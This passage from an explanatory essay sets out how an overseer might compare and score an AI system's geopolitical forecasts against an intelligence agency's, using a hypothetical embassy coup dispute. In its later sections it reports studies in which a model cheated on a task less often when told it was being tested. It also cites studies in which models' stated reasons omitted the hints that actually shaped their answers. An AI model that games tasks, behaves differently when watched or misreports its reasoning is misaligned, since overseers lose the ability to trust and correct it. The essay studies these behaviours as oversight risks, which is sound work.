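The answer also doesn't make the two sources agree. If the general calls up his reservists, the odds that he intends to invade double. The agency should then raise its estimate from 70% to 82% and the AI should raise its estimate from 20% to 33%, which leaves them 49 points apart.

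It helps to look for questions with stronger links. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find them by having experts on AI risk build small networks of questions chosen for how informative the answers would be. In the general's case, a question about field hospitals at the border might have probabilities of 60% and 5%, which would keep the gap at 27.5 points. But the best signs often appear late, when the embassy has little time left to act on them.

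The more serious weakness is that nobody can score the link itself, because checking how often leaders who plan to invade call up reservists requires knowing which leaders planned to invade. A source that gets Q wrong can also revise the link afterwards. If no call-up comes, the agency may decide that the general plans to attack with the troops he has. The overseer can limit this by having both sources write down their conditional probabilities beforehand. Any later revision will then be visible, but the original link may still be wrong.

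### Conditional and causal questions

The answer to a conditional question is how likely one thing is if another happens. It is easy to mistake this for the answer to a causal question, which is what difference the other thing makes. Governments usually want the causal answer.

Imagine that the embassy sometimes evacuates because an informant has warned of a coup, and that evacuating has no effect at all on the plotters. There is a 20% chance of a warning. After a warning, the embassy evacuates 90% of the time and the chance of a coup is 60%. Without one, it evacuates 5% of the time and the chance of a coup is 5%. Then

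P(coup given evacuation) = (0.18 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.05) / 0.22 = 50%

P(coup given no evacuation) = (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.05) / 0.78 ≈ 6%.

A forecaster would be right to put the chance of a coup at 50% if the ambassador orders an evacuation and 6% if not, but a minister would be wrong to conclude that evacuations cause coups. If the ambassador decided whether to evacuate by tossing a coin, the chance of a coup would be 16% either way.

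Outcomes can settle some conditional questions. If the embassy evacuates, the overseer can score the forecast that assumed evacuation but must discard the one that assumed the embassy would stay. Outcomes can't settle the causal question of what difference evacuating makes in a single country, because the embassy either evacuates or stays, and the overseer sees only one result.

An AI that is accurate on ordinary questions may not be accurate on conditional ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before his November 2026 article, and that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditionals, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. This is consistent with GPT-4's trouble with Bayes' rule. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.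 They were working on a new measurement, so the finding may soon be out of date.

AI has a practical advantage on causal questions. If someone could list everything that affects both the evacuation and the coup, they could compare cases that differ only in the evacuation. Ten yes-or-no background facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask human forecasters about but feasible with an AI. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this and that nobody has studied how well it works. Another company, FutureSearch, already separates the two kinds of question. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a different tool when they control the condition. Neither approach helps if the list of background facts leaves out the informant.

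The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether AI can answer causal questions. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing, and play on as many times as they like. They then know the real distribution of outcomes and the real effect of the change, which historians can't know for real events. The experiment can show how much accuracy an AI loses in going from ordinary to conditional to causal questions. Although the real world is harder to forecast than a game, that loss might be similar there.

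The catastrophe dashboard shows why the distinction matters. Each model's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was higher when made conditional on unusually fast AI progress over the next six months, by a factor of 1.42 for the four models together. Fast progress might also be a sign of heavy investment or a race between countries, either of which could raise the risk by itself. The 1.42 includes any such effects reflected in the forecasts, so it can't be read as the benefit of slowing AI down.

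### Asking again with one fact changed

When an AI forecasts a 20% chance of a coup from a file of news reports, an overseer can ask the same question again without one of the reports, such as one saying that the army has not been paid. The overseer asks in a fresh session, where the AI has no memory of its first answer. If the forecast falls to 8%, the missing report accounts for most of the original 20%.

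The agency can't do this, because its analysts remember what they said and can't forget the informant. The nearest equivalent is to give the full file to one group of analysts and the shortened file to another, but forecasts vary from analyst to analyst, so the groups would have to be large. If individual analysts' forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take about 63 analysts in each group, which is more than most agencies have for one country.

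Reruns are especially good at exposing influences that should not be there. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then made the records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. Andrews and Sarkar added remarks to their stock questions, such as that the asker's phone battery was at 70%, and most of these remarks made the forecasts significantly less coherent. *Fake Date Tests*, by Eliseev and Seleznev, uses the sensitivity of economic forecasts to the prompt to look for signs that a model is drawing on knowledge of later events.

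A rerun shows which facts the forecast depends on, but the overseer still has to judge whether it should depend on them. The overseer can judge this easily for a phone battery, but needs some knowledge of coups to judge it for the soldiers' pay.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The reasons an AI gives for a forecast may not be the ones that produced it. Researchers usually test this by adding a suggested answer to a question, checking that the model's answer changes, and then looking for this hint in its stated reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic in which the stated reasons were faithful as little as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint.

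It also cites a follow-up on twelve models that write out private working before they answer. The working mentioned the hint in 87.5% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 28.6%. The follow-up counted keywords, a crude measure because a model can mention a hint in order to reject it. Still, an overseer who sees only the final answer probably misses a lot, and should ask the developer for the working too.

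Another approach is to alter an AI's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it. The results vary with the model and the task. One study that the paper cites found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it covered only three models and one kind of hint.

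The overseer can test the AI's explanation of its coup forecast the same way. If the explanation for its 20% is the army's loyalty, the overseer can remove every report about the army and ask again. A jump to 45% would support the explanation, while no change would count against it unless the remaining reports also support a forecast of about 20%. Nobody can test the agency's explanation this way, so a convincing briefing from an analyst deserves some of the same suspicion.

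### From scored questions to unscored ones

The case for trusting an AI's forecasts about 2050 depends on its record with shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute treats parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench as some reason to trust the dashboard, but every question used for that result had been resolved by July 2026.

Forecasters who are accurate on one subject are not always accurate on another, even when both can be scored. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo with an unusually good reputation. Its technical forecasts about AI held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. This is only one essay by one forecaster. Alexander describes the opposite pattern in top human and AI forecasters, who do well on most subjects but have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year.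 An error like that could affect the catastrophe forecasts on both sides, and testing the forecasters on elections would not reveal it.

The step is even riskier if the AI can tell when it is being tested, because it may then behave differently on questions that nobody will check. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the same line made hardly any difference (57% and 53%). Such behaviour may also be getting harder to catch. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, judging by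 the institute's tests of models before release.

These were not forecasting tests, and they don't show that any AI forecaster takes less care over questions it expects nobody to score. But a forecaster that did could easily spot such questions, since one about 2050 plainly has no answer yet. A government could get around this by using its archives, which may record what a foreign general turned out to have planned thirty years ago. If the file is unpublished, the overseer can change the names and dates, give the AI the evidence that analysts had then, and score its answer about the general's intentions. There will be few such files, and they will over-represent plots that somebody uncovered.

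## How should an overseer run the comparison and act on the result?

An overseer who expects more disputes like the one about the coup can commission a trial before the next one. Mandel proposed a trial for the US agencies in 2019, after criticising the study that compared intelligence reports with the ICPM. Individual analysts or small teams, using their usual methods, would answer the same questions as traders on the ICPM. Some analysts would use the seven phrases approved by an intelligence directive, such as "likely", and others would give percentages from the start. Comparing those two groups would show how much the phrases reduce accuracy. Mandel thought the trial would be easy in principle, and that the main difficulty was that agencies rarely allow one.

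### A trial in nine steps

An AI system can take the market's place in this design. Each of these steps prevents a particular error.

1. The official who will use the forecasts chooses the questions. A developer or an agency would lean towards the subjects it does well on. This step also keeps the trial relevant. One official told Samotin and colleagues that supporters of forecasting platforms cared too much about "asking things that can be measured", and another wanted the National Security Council's requests to guide the questions.
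2. The overseer fixes the wording, and the rules for deciding the answer, before anyone forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a forecast that Syria's president will probably fall "soon". If he went into exile two years later, each side could read the word in its own favour. A deadline of 31 December 2015 would have settled the matter.
3. Both sides hand in sealed forecasts on the same day, so that neither has fresher news or can copy the other. ICPM traders could choose their moment, but analysts usually have to answer when a policymaker asks.
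4. Both sides give numbers. If the agency gives only words, a reader's mistakes in translating them will count against the analysts. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that analysts can leave the published report as it is and record a percentage for internal use.
5. The overseer combines both sides' forecasts in the same way. If the AI's entry is the median of ten runs, the agency's should be the median of several analysts, and any recalibration should use earlier questions and apply to both. Without this step, the benefit of averaging can look like insight. The overseer should also score the single estimate that the agency would normally send to the minister, since that is what the AI would replace.
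6. Both sides get the same information, or the overseer records the difference. Otherwise the overseer may credit analysts with judgement when they had an informant, or blame the AI for lacking one.
7. The developer freezes the AI, including its prompts, search tools and final formula. An updated version counts as a new entrant. This prevents a record from passing to a system that did not earn it.
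8. The overseer names one measure and the number of questions in advance. Anyone who can choose among twenty measures afterwards will probably find one that favours the preferred side.
9. Two judges with no stake in the result decide each outcome separately, without seeing the forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser would let analysts log their own outcomes, which is reasonable when an agency only wants to learn from its mistakes but too tempting in a contest.

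The ICPM's traders were volunteers, but a fair trial should use the analysts whom the agency would ordinarily assign to the country. They should also expect their managers to see their forecasts. Mandel suggests that having to answer for their forecasts may make analysts more cautious on important subjects. If so, they could give bolder forecasts in an anonymous app than they would under their own names.

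With an AI, the overseer can also test how much the secret files help, which the contest between the amateurs and the ICPM could not show. The overseer can run two frozen copies of the AI on the same questions, one with the files and one without. The copies are otherwise identical, so any lasting difference in their scores comes from the files. This would measure only how much the files help the AI, since analysts might use them better or worse.

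A realistic lead takes hundreds of questions to detect, so it makes sense to run the trial permanently alongside the agency's ordinary work.

### Scoring questions that must stay secret

A government that asks a commercial AI company for the chance of a coup in one particular country reveals its concern to the company. The government can avoid this by running the AI on its own classified network. A cheaper method is to ask an outside system about every country in the region, which hides which country it is worried about and supplies more outcomes to score.

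Officials disagree about how much secrecy a forecasting platform needs. Of the 18 who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion on future crowd platforms, nine wanted an unclassified one, three a classified one and six both. One feared that an open platform would leak, while another found the classified market too "myopic". *Keeping Score*, a white paper by Horowitz, Ciocca, Kahn and Ruhl, describes a shortage of participants on classified networks. That shortage matters much less with an AI, which can be run as many times as the computers allow.

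A few judges with security clearances, preferably from outside the agency, for example from an inspector general's office, can hold the questions, forecasts and outcomes and certify the scores. When a question is no longer sensitive, perhaps after five years, the government can release it along with both forecasts.

Outsiders then need assurance that nobody has altered the forecasts in the meantime. A cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, provides this because changing even one digit in the file produces a different string. The judges publish the string on the day both sides submit their forecasts, and anyone can check it against the file years later. The file should also contain some random characters. If it held only a known question and a percentage, an outsider could discover the forecast by trying all 101 whole-number percentages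 until one produced the published string.

Until the release, the public and most legislators would see only totals, but even totals can reveal individual forecasts. For example, the agency might publish a running sum of its squared errors. If the sum rises from 4.40 to 4.89 when one more question closes, the difference is 0.49, so the agency must have given a 70% probability to something that did not happen or 30% to something that did. Publishing results in batches of twenty or more is safer.

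A total score also leaves out most of what an overseer would want to know. An AI that leads by 0.01 over 100 questions might be slightly better on all of them, or it might lead by 0.033 on 90 economic questions and trail by 0.20 on ten about coups, which would give the same total. Without the individual forecasts, Mandel could not have shown that the readers in the earlier study forecast about as well as the market.

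A reasonable compromise is to publish four figures for each group of questions the overseer named in advance: the number of questions, the agency's score, the AI's score, and the average squared difference between their forecasts. Anyone can put the last three into the formula for blending two sources and calculate how much weight to give the AI on coups. Readers still couldn't tell from these figures that five of the ten coup questions concerned the same country, so the judges should also publish a standard error that allows for linked questions.

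### At what probability should the overseer act?

A more accurate probability helps only if somebody has decided what to do at each level of risk. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) urged policymakers to develop systems for attaching measures of utility to possible outcomes. For a choice between acting and not acting, two amounts are enough. Let C be the cost of acting when the event doesn't happen, and L the loss that acting averts when it does. If the probability is p, then

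expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of not acting = p × L.

Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + L).

L is net of the cost of evacuating. If an evacuation costs $4 million whether or not there is a coup, and a coup with the staff still in place costs $10 million, then L is $6 million.

Here are two decisions the embassy might face, with invented costs:

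| | Keep an aircraft on standby | Evacuate the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if there is no coup (C) | $0.1 million | $4 million |
| Loss averted if there is one (L) | $0.9 million | $6 million |
| Act above | 10% | 40% |
| At the agency's 70% | hire the aircraft | evacuate |
| At the AI's 20% | hire the aircraft | stay |

The overseer can hire the aircraft without deciding which forecast to believe, because both are above the 10% threshold. The evacuation does require that decision, because one forecast is above the 40% threshold and the other is below it.

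The formula requires only a judgment of how many times worse a missed coup is than a needless alarm, so officials can use it even if they refuse to put a dollar value on their colleagues' lives. An ambassador who would accept up to nine needless alarms to avoid one missed coup has a threshold of 10%. If the limit were one and a half alarms, the threshold would be 40%.

One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed argued that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. The difference does not matter when both numbers fall on the same side of the threshold, as they do with the aircraft. But nobody can tell how often this happens without writing the thresholds down.

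Thresholds also bear on which measure to name for the trial. Scale the costs so that C + L = 1, which makes the threshold equal to C, and suppose the overseer faces decisions with every threshold from 0 to 1 equally often. A forecast of f leads the overseer to act whenever the threshold is below f. If the event doesn't happen, the average cost of acting needlessly is

∫ t dt from 0 to f = f²/2.

If it does happen, the average cost of failing to act is

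∫ (1 − t) dt from f to 1 = (1 − f)²/2.

Both are half the Brier score, so the Brier score suits an overseer whose decisions vary widely. An embassy that mostly weighs minor precautions, with thresholds between 5% and 15%, might prefer to add up the losses it would have had from acting on each source's forecasts at those thresholds. But then only disputes where the forecasts fall on opposite sides of a threshold would affect the comparison, so the trial would need even more questions.

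### What is it worth to learn who is right?

The overseer can also work out how much to spend on settling the dispute. Suppose, for simplicity, that one of the two forecasts is exactly right and the overseer thinks each is equally likely to be. The overall chance of a coup is then 45%, which is above 40%, so the overseer should evacuate, at an expected cost of 0.55 × $4 million = $2.2 million.

Suppose the overseer could find out which forecast is right before deciding. If the agency's forecast is right, evacuating has an expected cost of 0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million. If the AI's is right, staying has an expected cost of 0.2 × $6 million = $1.2 million. Finding out would therefore lower the expected cost from $2.2 million to $1.2 million, so it is worth up to $1 million. For the aircraft, the same calculation gives zero, because the overseer would hire it whichever forecast was right.

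A record of past disputes reduces the value of further inquiry. If the overseer concludes from the record that the AI's forecast has an 80% chance of being the right one, the overall chance of a coup is 30% and the staff should stay, at an expected cost of $1.8 million. Learning which forecast is right would then be worth $0.6 million.

Real inquiries are seldom conclusive. Suppose the odds are even again, and the overseer can ask a third team to study the dispute. Such teams identify the better forecast 75% of the time. If the team sides with the agency, the chance of a coup rises to 57.5% and the overseer evacuates. If it sides with the AI, the chance falls to 32.5% and the staff stay. The study lowers the expected cost to about $1.83 million, so it is worth about $375,000. A team that is right 60% of the time or less is worth nothing, because the chance of a coup stays at 40% or higher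 even when the team sides with the AI, and the overseer still evacuates.

The coup could also come while the embassy waits for the study. If the 45% risk is spread evenly over the six months, the chance of this during a one-week study is about 1.7%. At $6 million, that is an average loss of about $104,000. The $1.83 million already includes about $38,000 of this, for cases in which the team would have sided with the AI and the staff would have stayed anyway. Waiting therefore adds about $66,000, and the study is still worthwhile if the team charges less than about $309,000. If the agency's informant has said the coup will come next Tuesday, the embassy should not wait for the study.

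### Why agencies ignored good forecasts before

The ICPM had a decade of scored forecasts but very little influence. Samotin and colleagues tested five explanations for this in 25 interviews, all held after the market's funding had run out. They asked what would help new forecasting projects last beyond the research stage and sorted the answers by explanation, where one answer could count towards several.

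| Explanation | What it means | Interviewees who cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts gain nothing professionally by using the forecasts | 15 |
| Lack of interest | Decision-makers don't find numerical probabilities useful | 14 |
| Perceived efficacy | People don't know how accurate the forecasts are | 12 |
| Ease of use | The platform is too awkward or slow | 2 |
| Lack of transparency | People distrust a method they can't follow | 2 |

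The gap between the first three explanations and the last two is much too large to be chance, but the order of the first three means little. The interviewees had direct knowledge of the forecasting projects, and many had worked with them, so they may not represent the typical analyst. They reported their impressions of what went wrong, and nobody tested whether fixing any of these problems would have saved the market.

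Opacity apparently did not cause the ICPM's failure. Yet when Samotin and colleagues asked the same people what a report should include with a crowd's forecast, most asked for a description of the method, and several wanted to know who was in the crowd. Only one clearly asked for the platform's past accuracy, which is the most useful thing to know about an opaque source.

The market also had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint estimates for all the US intelligence agencies, took charge of it and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, June 2022) reported that the council planned to pilot a crowd platform again.

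Many interviewees thought that a senior "champion" could solve most of this by asking for the forecasts and paying for them. One argued that a few stories of forecasts that had changed important decisions would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy. Such stories may work in a bureaucracy, but they are a poor way to choose between sources, because anyone can find a few about almost any forecaster.

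Sixty percent supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others expected analysts to treat this as a formality. The rule also encourages analysts to agree with the forecast, because agreeing saves them from writing an explanation. This problem is more serious when the forecast comes from an AI.

An agency that won't enter a contest might still agree to score itself. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts log their key judgements in a central database whenever they submit a report. The database would date each judgement and prompt them to enter the outcome when it is due. Managers would mark the most important judgements beforehand, so that nobody could decide afterwards that the misses were minor. The log would also show whether the agency had considered an event before it happened, and whether the long review process makes forecasts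 more accurate. It would help good analysts who miss one famous coup, because they currently have no record to point to.

AI already has champions among the CIA's leaders. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reports that director John Ratcliffe believes the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* reports that deputy director Michael Ellis revealed in a talk that the agency had used AI to produce its first autonomous intelligence report. However, a written report isn't a scored forecast, and it could be as hard to score as the human-written reports that Stastny and Lehner studied.

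Outsiders can't easily find out whether the agencies track accuracy. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which focuses on Britain, concludes that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret and that governments exempt them from many of the rules. The agencies didn't adopt the ICPM despite its good record, and they could now adopt an AI system that has no record, especially if senior officials like it.

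### When analysts start copying the AI

*CIA moves to embed AI across intelligence workflows* describes a plan to put AI "co-workers" on all of the agency's analytic platforms. They would draft assessments and look for patterns, and human officers would make the final judgement. This division of labour is sensible in many ways, but it makes a fair comparison harder to run later, because once every analyst works from an AI's draft, there is no separate human forecast to compare with an AI's. An overseer who wants to know how well the agency forecasts on its own needs to start collecting its forecasts before the AI is deployed.

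The damage may not show up in anyone's scores. Suppose the analysts and the AI each have a Brier score of 0.110, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging the two gives 0.100. When the analysts first see the AI's forecasts, they might move about halfway towards them, which improves the agency's own score to 0.100. Over the years, new analysts arrive who have never forecast without the AI, and they mostly repeat its number. The agency's score drifts back to 0.110, and the AI's is still 0.110. But averaging the two no longer helps, because they are now the same forecast.

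Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, has a similar worry about digital platforms in general. *Judgment Under Tempo* argues that tools which reward speed can gradually wear away deeper understanding, and that this rarely shows as an immediate error. The same would happen in the coup dispute. An agency that once answered 70% might see the AI's 20% and settle on 30%. The overseer would take this for near-agreement and leave the staff in place, and nobody would ask about the informant.

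An overseer has a reason to keep the agency even if its forecasts add nothing to the AI's, because the agency also gathers information. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as a service to which decision-makers delegate both their senses and their sense-making. An AI might take over much of the sense-making, but somebody still has to recruit sources, such as a colonel who knows about a plot.

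Harford raises a different objection in his October 2026 column. He argues that forecasts are often valuable for the process that produces them, and that someone who has an AI write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. A good planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to consider several possible futures, and Harford cites research in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. This is a good reason for analysts to make forecasts, but not for an overseer to act on them when the AI's are more accurate.

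Harford is also uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control these systems, since people often make predictions to shape what happens. A company whose AI helps decide when embassies close has some influence over foreign policy, even if it doesn't want any. If the government runs a frozen copy on its own computers, the company at least can't change the forecasts unnoticed.

The simplest protection against copying is to have analysts record one forecast before they see the AI's and a revised one afterwards. The agency would score both. If the revised forecasts are better than both the AI's and the analysts' first ones, the analysts are adding something. One interviewee suggested training analysts to disagree with a forecasting platform, and the agency could use the paired scores to see which of them do it well. Managers would have to treat the first forecast as real work,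 because analysts who know the AI's number is coming may not try very hard.

Even a first forecast isn't independent if an AI chose and summarised everything the analyst read. So the agency should also assign a random tenth of its questions to analysts who work without AI tools. If their forecasts get worse over the years, the agency's own skill is fading. The overseer would still receive the AI's forecasts on those questions and could average them with the analysts' forecasts, so withholding the AI's forecasts from the analysts need not reduce accuracy.
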